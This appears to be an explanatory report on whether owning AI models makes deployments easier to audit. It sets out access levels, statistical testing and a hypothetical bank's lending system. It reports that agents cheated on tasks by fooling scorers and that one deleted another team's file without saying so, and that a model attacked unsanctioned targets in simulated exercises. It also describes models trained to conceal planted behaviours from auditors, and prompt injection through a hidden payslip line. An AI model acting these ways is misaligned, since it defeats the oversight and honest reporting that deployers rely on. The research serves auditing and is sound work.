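# Does Building AI Components In-House Make Deployments Easier to Audit?

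## What is being compared, and what it means to audit a deployment

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. Most organisations that put one to work did not make it. They call it through an API, an interface through which they send inputs to a model on someone else's machines and get outputs back, or they download a published model and run it themselves. A few train their own. The organisation that supplies a model or AI system is its provider. The organisation that uses the system in its own work, and answers to the people affected, is the deployer. (The EU's AI Act gives both words narrower legal meanings.)

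During 2026, several well-known companies moved work from rented models to models they call their own. One argument for doing so is that a deployer can check its own model more thoroughly than someone else's. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of rented language models, describes the problem with renting, which is that the deploying firm is responsible for the system but the provider controls the model inside it. How far ownership solves this problem depends on what the deployer owns and what the check has to establish.

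### Five arrangements

The choice between "in-house" and "API" covers at least five arrangements.

- A closed model over its developer's API. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, stay on the developer's machines. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, worked this way for years with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*.
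- A closed model that the provider fine-tunes for the deployer. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. The deployer sends examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights.
- An open-weight model on a third party's machines. Anyone may download the weights of such a model, usually without its training data, but the deployer pays a hosting company to run it.
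- An open-weight model on the deployer's own machines, with or without fine-tuning.
- A model that the deployer trains from scratch. Microsoft did this with a model of about a trillion parameters, which Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes as trained without distillation, that is, without learning from the outputs of other companies' models.

Actual cases do not always fit one of these. In August 2026 Harvey released Tenet, which the press called its first in-house model. According to its *Tenet Research Preview*, Harvey started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further for two months on about 150 Nvidia chips. The training ran on the platform of another company, Fireworks AI. That platform also serves models, and Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* advertises that customers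 can move a newly trained model into production without leaving the platform. By a stricter test, a component is in-house if the deployer holds it, runs it and can change it, whoever first made it. Harvey can clearly change Tenet, but whether it also holds and runs the model depends on where the model is hosted.

Whether a component counts as in-house also depends on who is using it. A law firm that buys Tenet from Harvey has a supplier, just as Harvey did before. Microsoft built its own model in-house, but a customer who buys access to it through Microsoft's cloud service is using an API.

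### The parts of a system

A hypothetical bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. The model's weights are only one part of the system that processes each application. A system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every input, sets out the bank's lending policy. Retrieval software fetches pages from the credit manual and the applicant's account history. Filters remove details the model should not see and block replies staff should not act on. Tools let the model query a credit bureau. Serving software loads the weights and runs them with particular settings, and logs record the inputs and outputs.

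An unfair refusal can start in any of these. An outdated page of the credit manual could lead the system to reject a creditworthy applicant, whichever model it uses. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in language-model applications, treats the assembled system as the thing to govern and calls it a misconception to govern the model instead. It also argues that no single actor sees all of the system's behaviour or risk. The model's provider accounts for the base weights and training data through published documentation and evaluation reports, while whoever fine-tunes the model accounts for that work through records of it.

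Who usually holds each part depends on the arrangement:

| Part | Closed model, API | Closed model, provider fine-tunes | Open weights, third-party host | Open weights, own machines | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider | Host; deployer can download the base model | Deployer | Deployer |
| System prompt | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
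| Retrieval | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Filters | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Host and deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Tools | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Serving software | Provider | Provider | Host | Deployer | Deployer |
| Logs | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Host and deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

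A bank that uses a model through a plain API still holds its own prompt, retrieval system, tools, filters and traffic logs, but it lacks the model's weights and the serving software.

A deployer can also rent a whole agent runtime, the software that lets a model work through a long task with tools, from an AI company. Pereyra (2026) explains in *Why we Built our own Cloud Agent Infrastructure* that these runtimes keep an agent's working memory, intermediate files and tool results in the provider's cloud. Harvey, where Pereyra is president, built its own runtime instead. Pereyra lists a complete record of what every agent did, open to inspection, among the things law firms will need from a runtime. Harvey was running its own, mostly with other companies' models, two months before it released Tenet. A deployer can evidently bring the record-keeping in-house while still renting the model.

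### What counts as an audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against criteria fixed in advance. *Auditing a Moving Target* defines an audit by its purpose, as the action that fulfils accountability for an algorithmic decision. Together, they give a workable definition of an audit as a documented check of a specific system against stated criteria, with evidence another person can examine. For the bank, one criterion might be that applicants with the same finances get the same recommendation whatever their sex, within a margin the bank recorded before checking the results.

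An evaluation can be much looser than an audit. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet fully completed 19.7% of the tasks on Harvey's legal benchmark, against 10.8% for the unmodified Kimi K3. That result is useful for choosing a model, but it does not establish that one law firm's installation meets any particular duty. Monitoring means continuing to watch a system while it is in use. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Pereyra says that once a model is live, Harvey watches engagement, uptime, efficiency and what he calls "angry customer emails". Cen and Alur count ongoing monitoring as a form of auditing, so the boundary is partly a matter of convention. The distinction is still useful because a firm can evaluate and monitor a system extensively and still have no evidence to give a regulator who asks about unfair refusals.

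How much in-house ownership helps an audit also depends on who does the auditing. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and from third parties, such as regulators and journalists, who act independently of it. If the bank trains its own model, its staff can examine the model's internals, and so can a hired auditor if the contract allows. A journalist has no more access than before and may have less, because if the bank used a commercial model, outsiders could buy API access and test the same model.

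Auditors speak of three levels of access. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access extends to the weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation, logs and staff. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They also describe intermediate levels, such as seeing log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word or piece of a word. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit because it provides evidence about the exact model in use.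 The same training data can produce many different models, so the data alone cannot show how a particular model behaves.

White-box access to a model does not guarantee outside-the-box access. A bank that downloads an open-weight model can examine every parameter without knowing what data its maker trained it on. A bank that uses a model through an API has black-box access to the model but complete access to the bank's own prompt, manual and logs.

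To audit a deployment for safety-relevant behaviour, meaning behaviour that can harm people or break a legal duty, the deployer has to do three things. It has to inspect the system's parts and records, for instance by reading the prompt for an instruction that penalises part-time workers. It has to test the system by feeding in chosen applications and comparing the results, for instance using two files that differ only in the applicant's sex. And it has to explain particular outputs, so that an applicant who asks why the bank refused her gets an answer that is true of her case. An arrangement can work well for one of these tasks and poorly for another.

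### The case for building in-house

The claim that in-house systems are easier to audit bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately. Written out for the bank, they are:

1. Owners have more access. A bank that holds the weights can study the model's internal computations, which an API customer cannot.
2. More access finds more problems. The bank's auditors would catch unfair refusals that they would miss by sending in test applications.
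3. Owners control changes. The model that the bank audited in March is the one reading applications in June, unless the bank itself replaced it.
4. Owners can explain outputs. When an applicant asks for reasons, the bank can find them inside the model.
5. Owners know what the system is made of, including the data and the earlier models that went into it.
6. Owners use these advantages. The bank has people with the skill and time to look, and they do look.

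The first two premises have to hold together, because extra access adds little to an audit if it turns up nothing that ordinary testing would miss. Control over changes, explanation and knowledge of origins are separate benefits, so the case could still hold without one of them. It does need the last premise, because weights that nobody examines are no more useful to an audit than weights on someone else's machines.

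How far each premise holds also depends on the arrangement. If the bank downloads an open-weight model, it gets the access in the first premise and the control in the third, but little of the knowledge in the fifth. Microsoft AI gives the fifth premise as a reason for training from scratch, arguing that a company that cannot account for what shaped a model "cannot fully understand its behavior or credibly improve it."

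### Why firms moved in-house in 2026

Most of the firms that made the move in 2026 talked about cost. Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin (2026) in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*. Customers had begun using its agents heavily after a March update, and its use of tokens, the units providers bill by, rose twentyfold over the year. Margins turned positive again after Harvey released Tenet and made other changes to how it uses AI. Pereyra had already written in June that cost might be Harvey's most important reason for owning its runtime.

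Topping the benchmark with a closed model cost roughly $50 a task, according to Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, a post on earlier experiments with open-weight models. Fireworks AI puts Tenet at $5.92. The figures come from different months and models, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Harvey chose Kimi K3 as its base even though cheaper models were available. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, at $0.87.

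Microsoft's switch to its own models was smaller than the headlines suggested. In July, Bloomberg reported that the company had begun using them for some work. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, cites an unnamed source's figure of "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook, while Microsoft's Copilot assistant handles many millions a week. Wheatley gives cost as the motive. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, adds data residency (which country the data stays in) and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic. Microsoft confirmed the change in Excel later that month. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) claims that its smaller model matches the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and also runs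 on older and cheaper chips.

Other firms worried about their data. In June Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, and *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who saw an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. Some executives feared providers would learn their trade secrets and compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train on enterprise data. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that customers were in effect giving providers their knowledge as well as their money. ITPro's *We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models* also quotes him on the control that comes from "model independence", meaning the freedom to keep adjusting the balance between quality and cost.

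Auditing is rarely among the stated reasons. The clearest case is Harvey, whose post on its earlier experiments lists "deeper auditability" under governance, after legal expertise and cost. By this Harvey means full visibility into tool calls, intermediate decisions and reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer. A deployer that runs its own tools can log the tool calls under any of the five arrangements. The reasoning traces are a better argument for open weights, because the provider of a closed model can withhold them. When Harvey later announced Tenet, its stated reasons were performance, cost and the prospect of law firms owning specialised models, and no longer included auditing.

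A firm that moved in-house to save money may still have gained the access that an auditor wants. The motive matters to the sixth premise because saving money does not oblige anyone to examine the weights. In his talk for Sequoia Capital, Pereyra said that Harvey runs the same tests before release and the same monitoring afterwards whether or not it trained the model.

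## Inspection: what access to the model adds to an audit

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor cannot learn everything that matters from a model's outputs. Their argument weakens the case for testing rented and in-house models in the same way, as Harvey does.

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor with only black-box access has to guess which ones matter. The auditor can miss failures that depend on an unusual input, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Black-box access also keeps the auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. If the bank's rented model declines to assess an application, the cause might be the model or a filter that the provider placed in front of it, and the bank would see the same refusal either way. A system may also pass a simple statistical check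 for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the bias.

With white-box access, an auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. She can study the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, for signs of what information it is using. She can also fine-tune the model to find out whether a little more training brings out a dangerous ability that it does not normally show. Outside-the-box access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results lets her trace a fault to the decision that caused it and aim new tests at likely weak points.

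Cen and Alur instead treat black-box access as the minimum and would add further access only where a particular audit needs it. With queries, the bank can reuse the same test applications after it changes providers, because the tests assume nothing about how the model works. Queries are also cheap enough to repeat often, and they can cover cases that have not arisen yet. To decide whether an audit needs more than queries, Cen and Alur propose treating it as a hypothesis test. The bank would presume that the model treats men and women alike, decide how often it is willing to reach a wrong verdict, and then work out what evidence could overturn the presumption. If queries can supply that evidence, the audit does not require access to the weights. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, which may matter in a legal dispute.

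Both sides agree that auditors need to query the model. They disagree about how much more an auditor finds by inspecting its internals, and experiments can help settle that.

### Hunting for hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 language models with faults that the researchers had planted. They started from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained each one further to conceal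 it, in a milder and a stronger version.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by Anthropic. In the basic configuration, it could chat with the target model and set that model's system prompt. In 12 other configurations, it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. Another model judged whether any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model in each configuration, for more than 11,000 investigations in total.

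Plain chat found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did much better, and none of them looks at the model's internals:

| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour | What the tool requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | An ordinary chat API |
| Text completion, with prompt-writing helper | 58.0% | Raw text input without chat formatting |
| User sampling, with helper | 53.2% | Control over whose turn the model writes |
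| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% | Control over how the reply begins |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Access to activations |

Text completion gives the model a fragment of plain text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling sets the first words of the reply, and the model writes the rest. On their own, these tools did not improve the success rate, which stayed between 34.5% and 35.0%. The agent tended to neglect them, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used it. Success rose when the researchers added a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

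The five white-box tools had mixed results. Two of them steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which pushes its answers in some direction. The other three read the activations. Sparse autoencoders break them down into features that people can label, the logit lens shows which words are most likely partway through the model's computation, and activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. With the milder concealment training, white-box tools raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models. Steering towards honesty did more harm than good because the steered models often reported faults they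 did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which surfaced only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using plain chat, the agent uncovered it in 1 of 16 runs on one of the document-trained models. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8 by drawing the agent's attention to features about regulation, and activation oracles raised it to 14. With the helper, text completion and prefilling each reached 15. Both white-box access and better prompting therefore revealed a behaviour that plain chat usually missed.

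The comparison between the two kinds of access is not entirely fair, because the helper could aim its prompts at whatever the agent currently suspected, while the three activation-reading tools returned results from the same 50 general questions every time. Some of the gap may come from how much work went into each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such help to make less difference as agents improve, and Anthropic has since replaced Haiku 4.5 with a more capable successor. White-box access may also be more useful for finding other faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by Taylor and others (2025) in which human auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests, and black-box access was not enough.

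The hardest targets were the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### What chat APIs withhold

AuditBench classifies its three best tools as black-box because they do not use the model's activations, but a customer of a commercial API may still be unable to use any of them.

OpenAI's early models completed raw text. It later labelled that interface "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models on it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed shutdown dates of 28 September and 23 October for models that still worked this way, including GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. By November, these models were no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that they were shut down on schedule.

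Anthropic used to support prefilling more widely. Its *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main API, still explains how to prefill, but adds that some models return an error, and these appear to include all the recent ones. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of software for AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list prefilling among the things that can fail when customers move to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. User sampling is even harder over a chat API, which takes a list of messages and returns the assistant's next message, with no obvious way to request the user's.

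Other auditing methods need log probabilities. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) presents a technique that draws out suspected behaviours by tilting the model's choice of each token. It has to read the token probabilities, so it cannot run on an API that returns only text. The audit in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needs the probability of an answer that the auditor specifies, but some closed APIs return probabilities only for tokens the model produced. The researchers therefore used a weaker yes-or-no test on two OpenAI models, and the other closed models they tried did not support even that test.

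Few services provide log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Fireworks AI, whose platform Harvey used to train Tenet, gave them for only five candidate tokens at a time, while most others gave 20. According to *LLMbench* (2026), OpenAI's and Google's models returned usable log probabilities in April and Anthropic's did not. Google may since have stopped providing them on its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt found none on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them.

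Providers have reasons for such limits that are unrelated to auditing. With its newest models, Anthropic rejects a request that includes the model's earlier reasoning if the customer has changed any part of the conversation that came before it. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to make distillation harder. It also interferes with a useful experiment, in which an auditor changes the applicant's sex at the start of a long exchange and keeps the model's later reasoning fixed. The auditor can still rerun the whole exchange from the beginning.

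A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines faces none of these restrictions. It can send raw text, write the markers that open each turn, fix the start of a reply and read every probability. The most successful methods in AuditBench did not require looking inside the model, but they did require a kind of control that comes with running it. AuditBench therefore supports the first two premises of the case for building in-house better than the success of black-box tools might suggest. The advantage of running the model depends on the provider's policy, however, because OpenAI or Anthropic could open the same functions to auditors without releasing any weights.

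### Planted bias in medical models

Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are not much like unfair lending. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied a closer case in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open-weight model, to answer medical questions with one of three biases. Some models leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. To make each bias depend on the patient, they also trained the models to give the original answer when the relevant detail was missing.

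The researchers then audited 163 models that reliably showed their bias. The auditor was another open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, which started with ten of the target's biased answers and had 15 turns to work out what was wrong. It could question the target freely, but each request for a white-box tool's output used up two turns. A judge scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

The auditor did best on race and worst on age. Adding any of the three white-box tools to ordinary questioning helped with race. One of them, steering towards honesty, lowered the score on age by 0.21. A bank with the same tools could not tell beforehand whether they would help, because that depends on which bias the model has.

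Black-box auditing, which relies on ordinary questioning, succeeded mostly when a model's written reasoning revealed its bias. The researchers asked the models to reason step by step and measured how often the reasoning openly relied on the bias. That rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box auditing. An auditor can use this clue only if she can read the reasoning.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

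In both studies the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it, which made success easy to score. A bias that a lending model picked up by accident may behave differently, and some of the differences favour one tool while others favour another.

Planting a single behaviour can make it too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and others (2025), who showed that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerged from ordinary training might be spread more widely, and white-box tools might then do worse than they did in AuditBench. Text completion may also have succeeded partly because of how the behaviours were planted. It found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and these models had learned their behaviour from the same kind of plain text that the tool makes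 them write.

Careless planting can have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 models from an earlier set, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The training had damaged the models, which achieved 85.7% of the original model's score on ordinary conversation and only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, the logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. Some experiments may therefore have underrated white-box tools by testing them on damaged models.

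A bank's position also differs from that of the agent in AuditBench, which had to find an unknown fault in a model trained to hide it. Nobody trains a lending model to deny that it is unfair, and the bank already knows it has to check whether the model treats men and women differently. Matched test applications may answer that question directly. Deeper access helps more when the auditor does not know what to look for. In either case, the success rates in AuditBench are a poor guide to what a bank would find, because they varied so much with how the researchers trained the models.

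### Training data

Training data can show where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues add that it helps auditors investigate privacy and copyright problems and check whether the data included test questions, which would inflate the model's scores.

Neither AuditBench nor the clinical study measured how much training data helps, because neither gave it to the auditor. AuditBench does contain an indirect hint that it would help. In one of its test behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. White-box tools did not help the agent find this behaviour. With user sampling and the helper, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When asked to write the user's messages, the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in their training data. The agent had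 in effect recovered a sample of that data, which an auditor with access to the training data could have read directly.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can also reveal what the fine-tuning data was about. In work by Minder and others, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent that compared the two versions' activations inferred the subject of the data significantly more accurately than prompting did. The comparison requires the weights of both versions, which a deployer has if it fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines.

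Only a deployer that trains from scratch can expect to hold all the training data. One that fine-tunes an open-weight model has the examples it added, but usually not the data used to train the original model. If the bank's model learned a bias against part-time workers from that original data, the bank's own examples would not show it. A deployer that pays a provider to fine-tune a closed model is in the same position. OpenAI is phasing out this option: it closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

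### Access without ownership

An auditor does not have to own a model to examine it. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine the companies that build the most capable models, using confidential information under secure conditions. They define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors see and how far they have to take the company's word:

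| Level | Access to models and data | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and token scores, and with safety filters on or off | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Partial access to internals; subsets of the training data | Months | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
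| 3 | White-box access to all models; training data | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Even level 1 gives an auditor more access than an ordinary customer has. For example, an auditor who can switch off the provider's filters can tell whether a refusal came from the filters or the model.

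In practice, outside auditors had much less access than this when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same public access as ordinary users. A few collaborations with government institutes also included access to models' reasoning or internal documents, but access to weights and activations remained rare. Methods for granting it safely were also at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested software that keeps each side's confidential information hidden from the other during an evaluation, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

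A published audit of a provider would let thousands of deployers rely on one investigation, which few of them could afford themselves. But it would address different questions from the bank's. The proposal mainly covers dangers such as deliberate misuse, stolen models and large-scale accidents. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a model can behave differently when its system prompt, filters or retrieved documents change, and the bank supplies all of these. A clean report on the provider would therefore not show whether the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

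Downloading an open-weight model gives the bank immediate white-box access to it, which the proposal reserves for level 3. But the bank would still lack things that even a level 2 audit of the model's maker would include, such as samples of the training data, records of past incidents and interviews with staff.

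## Testing: what a deployer can learn from behaviour alone

The bank can find out for itself whether it refuses women more often than men with the same finances, because it chooses its system's inputs and sees every recommendation. For most such tests, it doesn't matter who made the model or where it runs.

### Testing the whole system

An unfair refusal can start in any part of the system, so the bank has to test the whole system by submitting a complete application where real ones arrive and recording what staff would see. Some parts need stand-ins, because a test that queries the real credit bureau could leave a mark on a real person's file.

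Old applications are a good source of realistic test cases. The bank can remove the names, run the files again and compare the recommendations with what its lending policy requires. Its loan officers may have been unfair too, so someone has to work out the right answer to each file instead of relying on the officers' past decisions.

To test for discrimination, the bank can copy an application, change only the applicant's sex and submit both versions. Any consistent difference between the decisions must come from that change. But this test won't detect the effect of a penalty for part-time work. A system with that penalty treats both versions alike, yet it refuses a higher share of women if the bank's female applicants are more likely than its male applicants to work part-time. To detect that, the bank has to compare refusal rates for real male and female applicants.

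Adversarial inputs come from people trying to make the system fail. For example, an applicant might hide a line in a payslip that tells the model to approve the loan, which is called prompt injection. The bank can have its own staff or a hired team try this before an applicant does.

Finally, loan officers can review a random sample of live recommendations each week. This catches cases that nobody thought to include in the prepared tests. It also avoids the problem that a model may recognise a prepared test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among the limits of outside evaluations. But a review of live decisions finds harm only after it has happened. Some errors stay hidden even then, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

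In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that the deployer write down measurable rules for acceptable behaviour, group its test cases by type of risk, and block a release if any group falls below its threshold. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests in one group and show no security violations in another. Separate groups matter because a bank's system could pass 99% of its tests overall and still fail every test involving an applicant who earns a salary abroad.

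### How many tests are enough

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on Anthropic's models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. A trial that small can reveal faults, but finding none would be weak evidence that there are none.

If the system mishandles a fraction *p* of applications, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* that would give this result at least 5% of the time, which is about 3/*n*. After 25 tests with no failures, the exact bound is about 11%. After 3,000, it is 0.1%, which still allows 100 failures in 100,000 decisions. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000 decisions, the bank would need about 300,000 tests with no failures.

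The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random draw from the applications the bank will receive, so 3,000 runs of one file count as only one case. The bound also doesn't cover attackers, whose inputs are not random. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site where the security company Gray Swan publishes safety tests of AI models, includes the results of a public contest held in November 2026. Participants broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the most resistant model within about 230 tries and the least resistant within about six.

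Comparing two groups takes more data than most people expect. Suppose the system refuses 10% of men and 12% of women. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a gap where none exists. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With refusal rates of 0.10 and 0.12, it gives about 3,800 men and 3,800 women. For a gap of one point instead of two, the bank would need about 14,700 of each.

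A test with paired applications needs fewer of them, because the two copies in each pair have the same finances and usually get the same answer. If the model refuses only the woman's version in 3% of pairs and only the man's in 1%, the gap is again two points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect it. Randomness in the model's answers makes more pairs get different answers, which raises the number needed. If those figures were 6% and 4%, the bank would need nearly 2,000 pairs.

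The same randomness means that one run is not enough to clear a file. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another, and they leave open how many runs would be enough. Even five runs have a 59% chance of missing a fault that appears in one run out of ten.

### What owning the model changes

Owning the model can make each test cheaper, which matters most when the tests are long. Running 3,000 of Harvey's legal tasks would cost about $150,000 with a top closed model and $18,000 with Tenet, at the per-task costs that Harvey and Fireworks AI reported. Loan recommendations are much shorter, and a bank could easily afford to test them. The output for the 7,600 cases in the comparison of men and women would cost about $114 at Kimi K3's price if each recommendation took 1,000 tokens, and the input would be charged separately.

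A provider may also cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, so that a large test competes with live applications for the same allowance. A bank with its own machines can run tests overnight on hardware it has already paid for, although it too can run out of capacity.

Usage terms may matter more. Submitting paired loan applications is ordinary use of an API, but trying to extract dangerous advice or defeat the filters can break the provider's rules and put the customer's account at risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Until a bank has such protection, or the provider's written permission, it has more freedom to attack a model that runs on its own machines. An open-weight model can come with licence terms too, but its maker can't cut off a copy the bank already holds.

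An owner can also fix the conditions of a test so that another person can rerun it and get the same result, which is useful in an audit. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the model picks the most likely word each time. Many APIs offer this setting, but the provider still controls the software and hardware, which an owner can freeze as well. Repeatable tests are less useful for estimating how often the live system fails. If the bank normally runs its model at a temperature of 0.7, it needs to test at 0.7 and accept some variation.

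### Who else tests the model

Many others besides the bank test a widely used API model. The developer tests it before release, and public institutes, security companies and researchers continue afterwards. If the bank trains a model for its own use, only the bank and the people it hires will test it.

A deployer can read the results of serious outside testing without paying for any tests itself. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its tests of OpenAI's model before public release. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. The model attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

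Few deployers could match the scale of public testing either. In a month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 kinds of harmful behaviour in 22 models, and 62,000 attempts succeeded. By December 2026, the company's contests had covered 147 models in 8.5 million conversations.

Its tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by fooling whatever program scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The results for 20 models, published in December 2026, differ enormously:

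| Model | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

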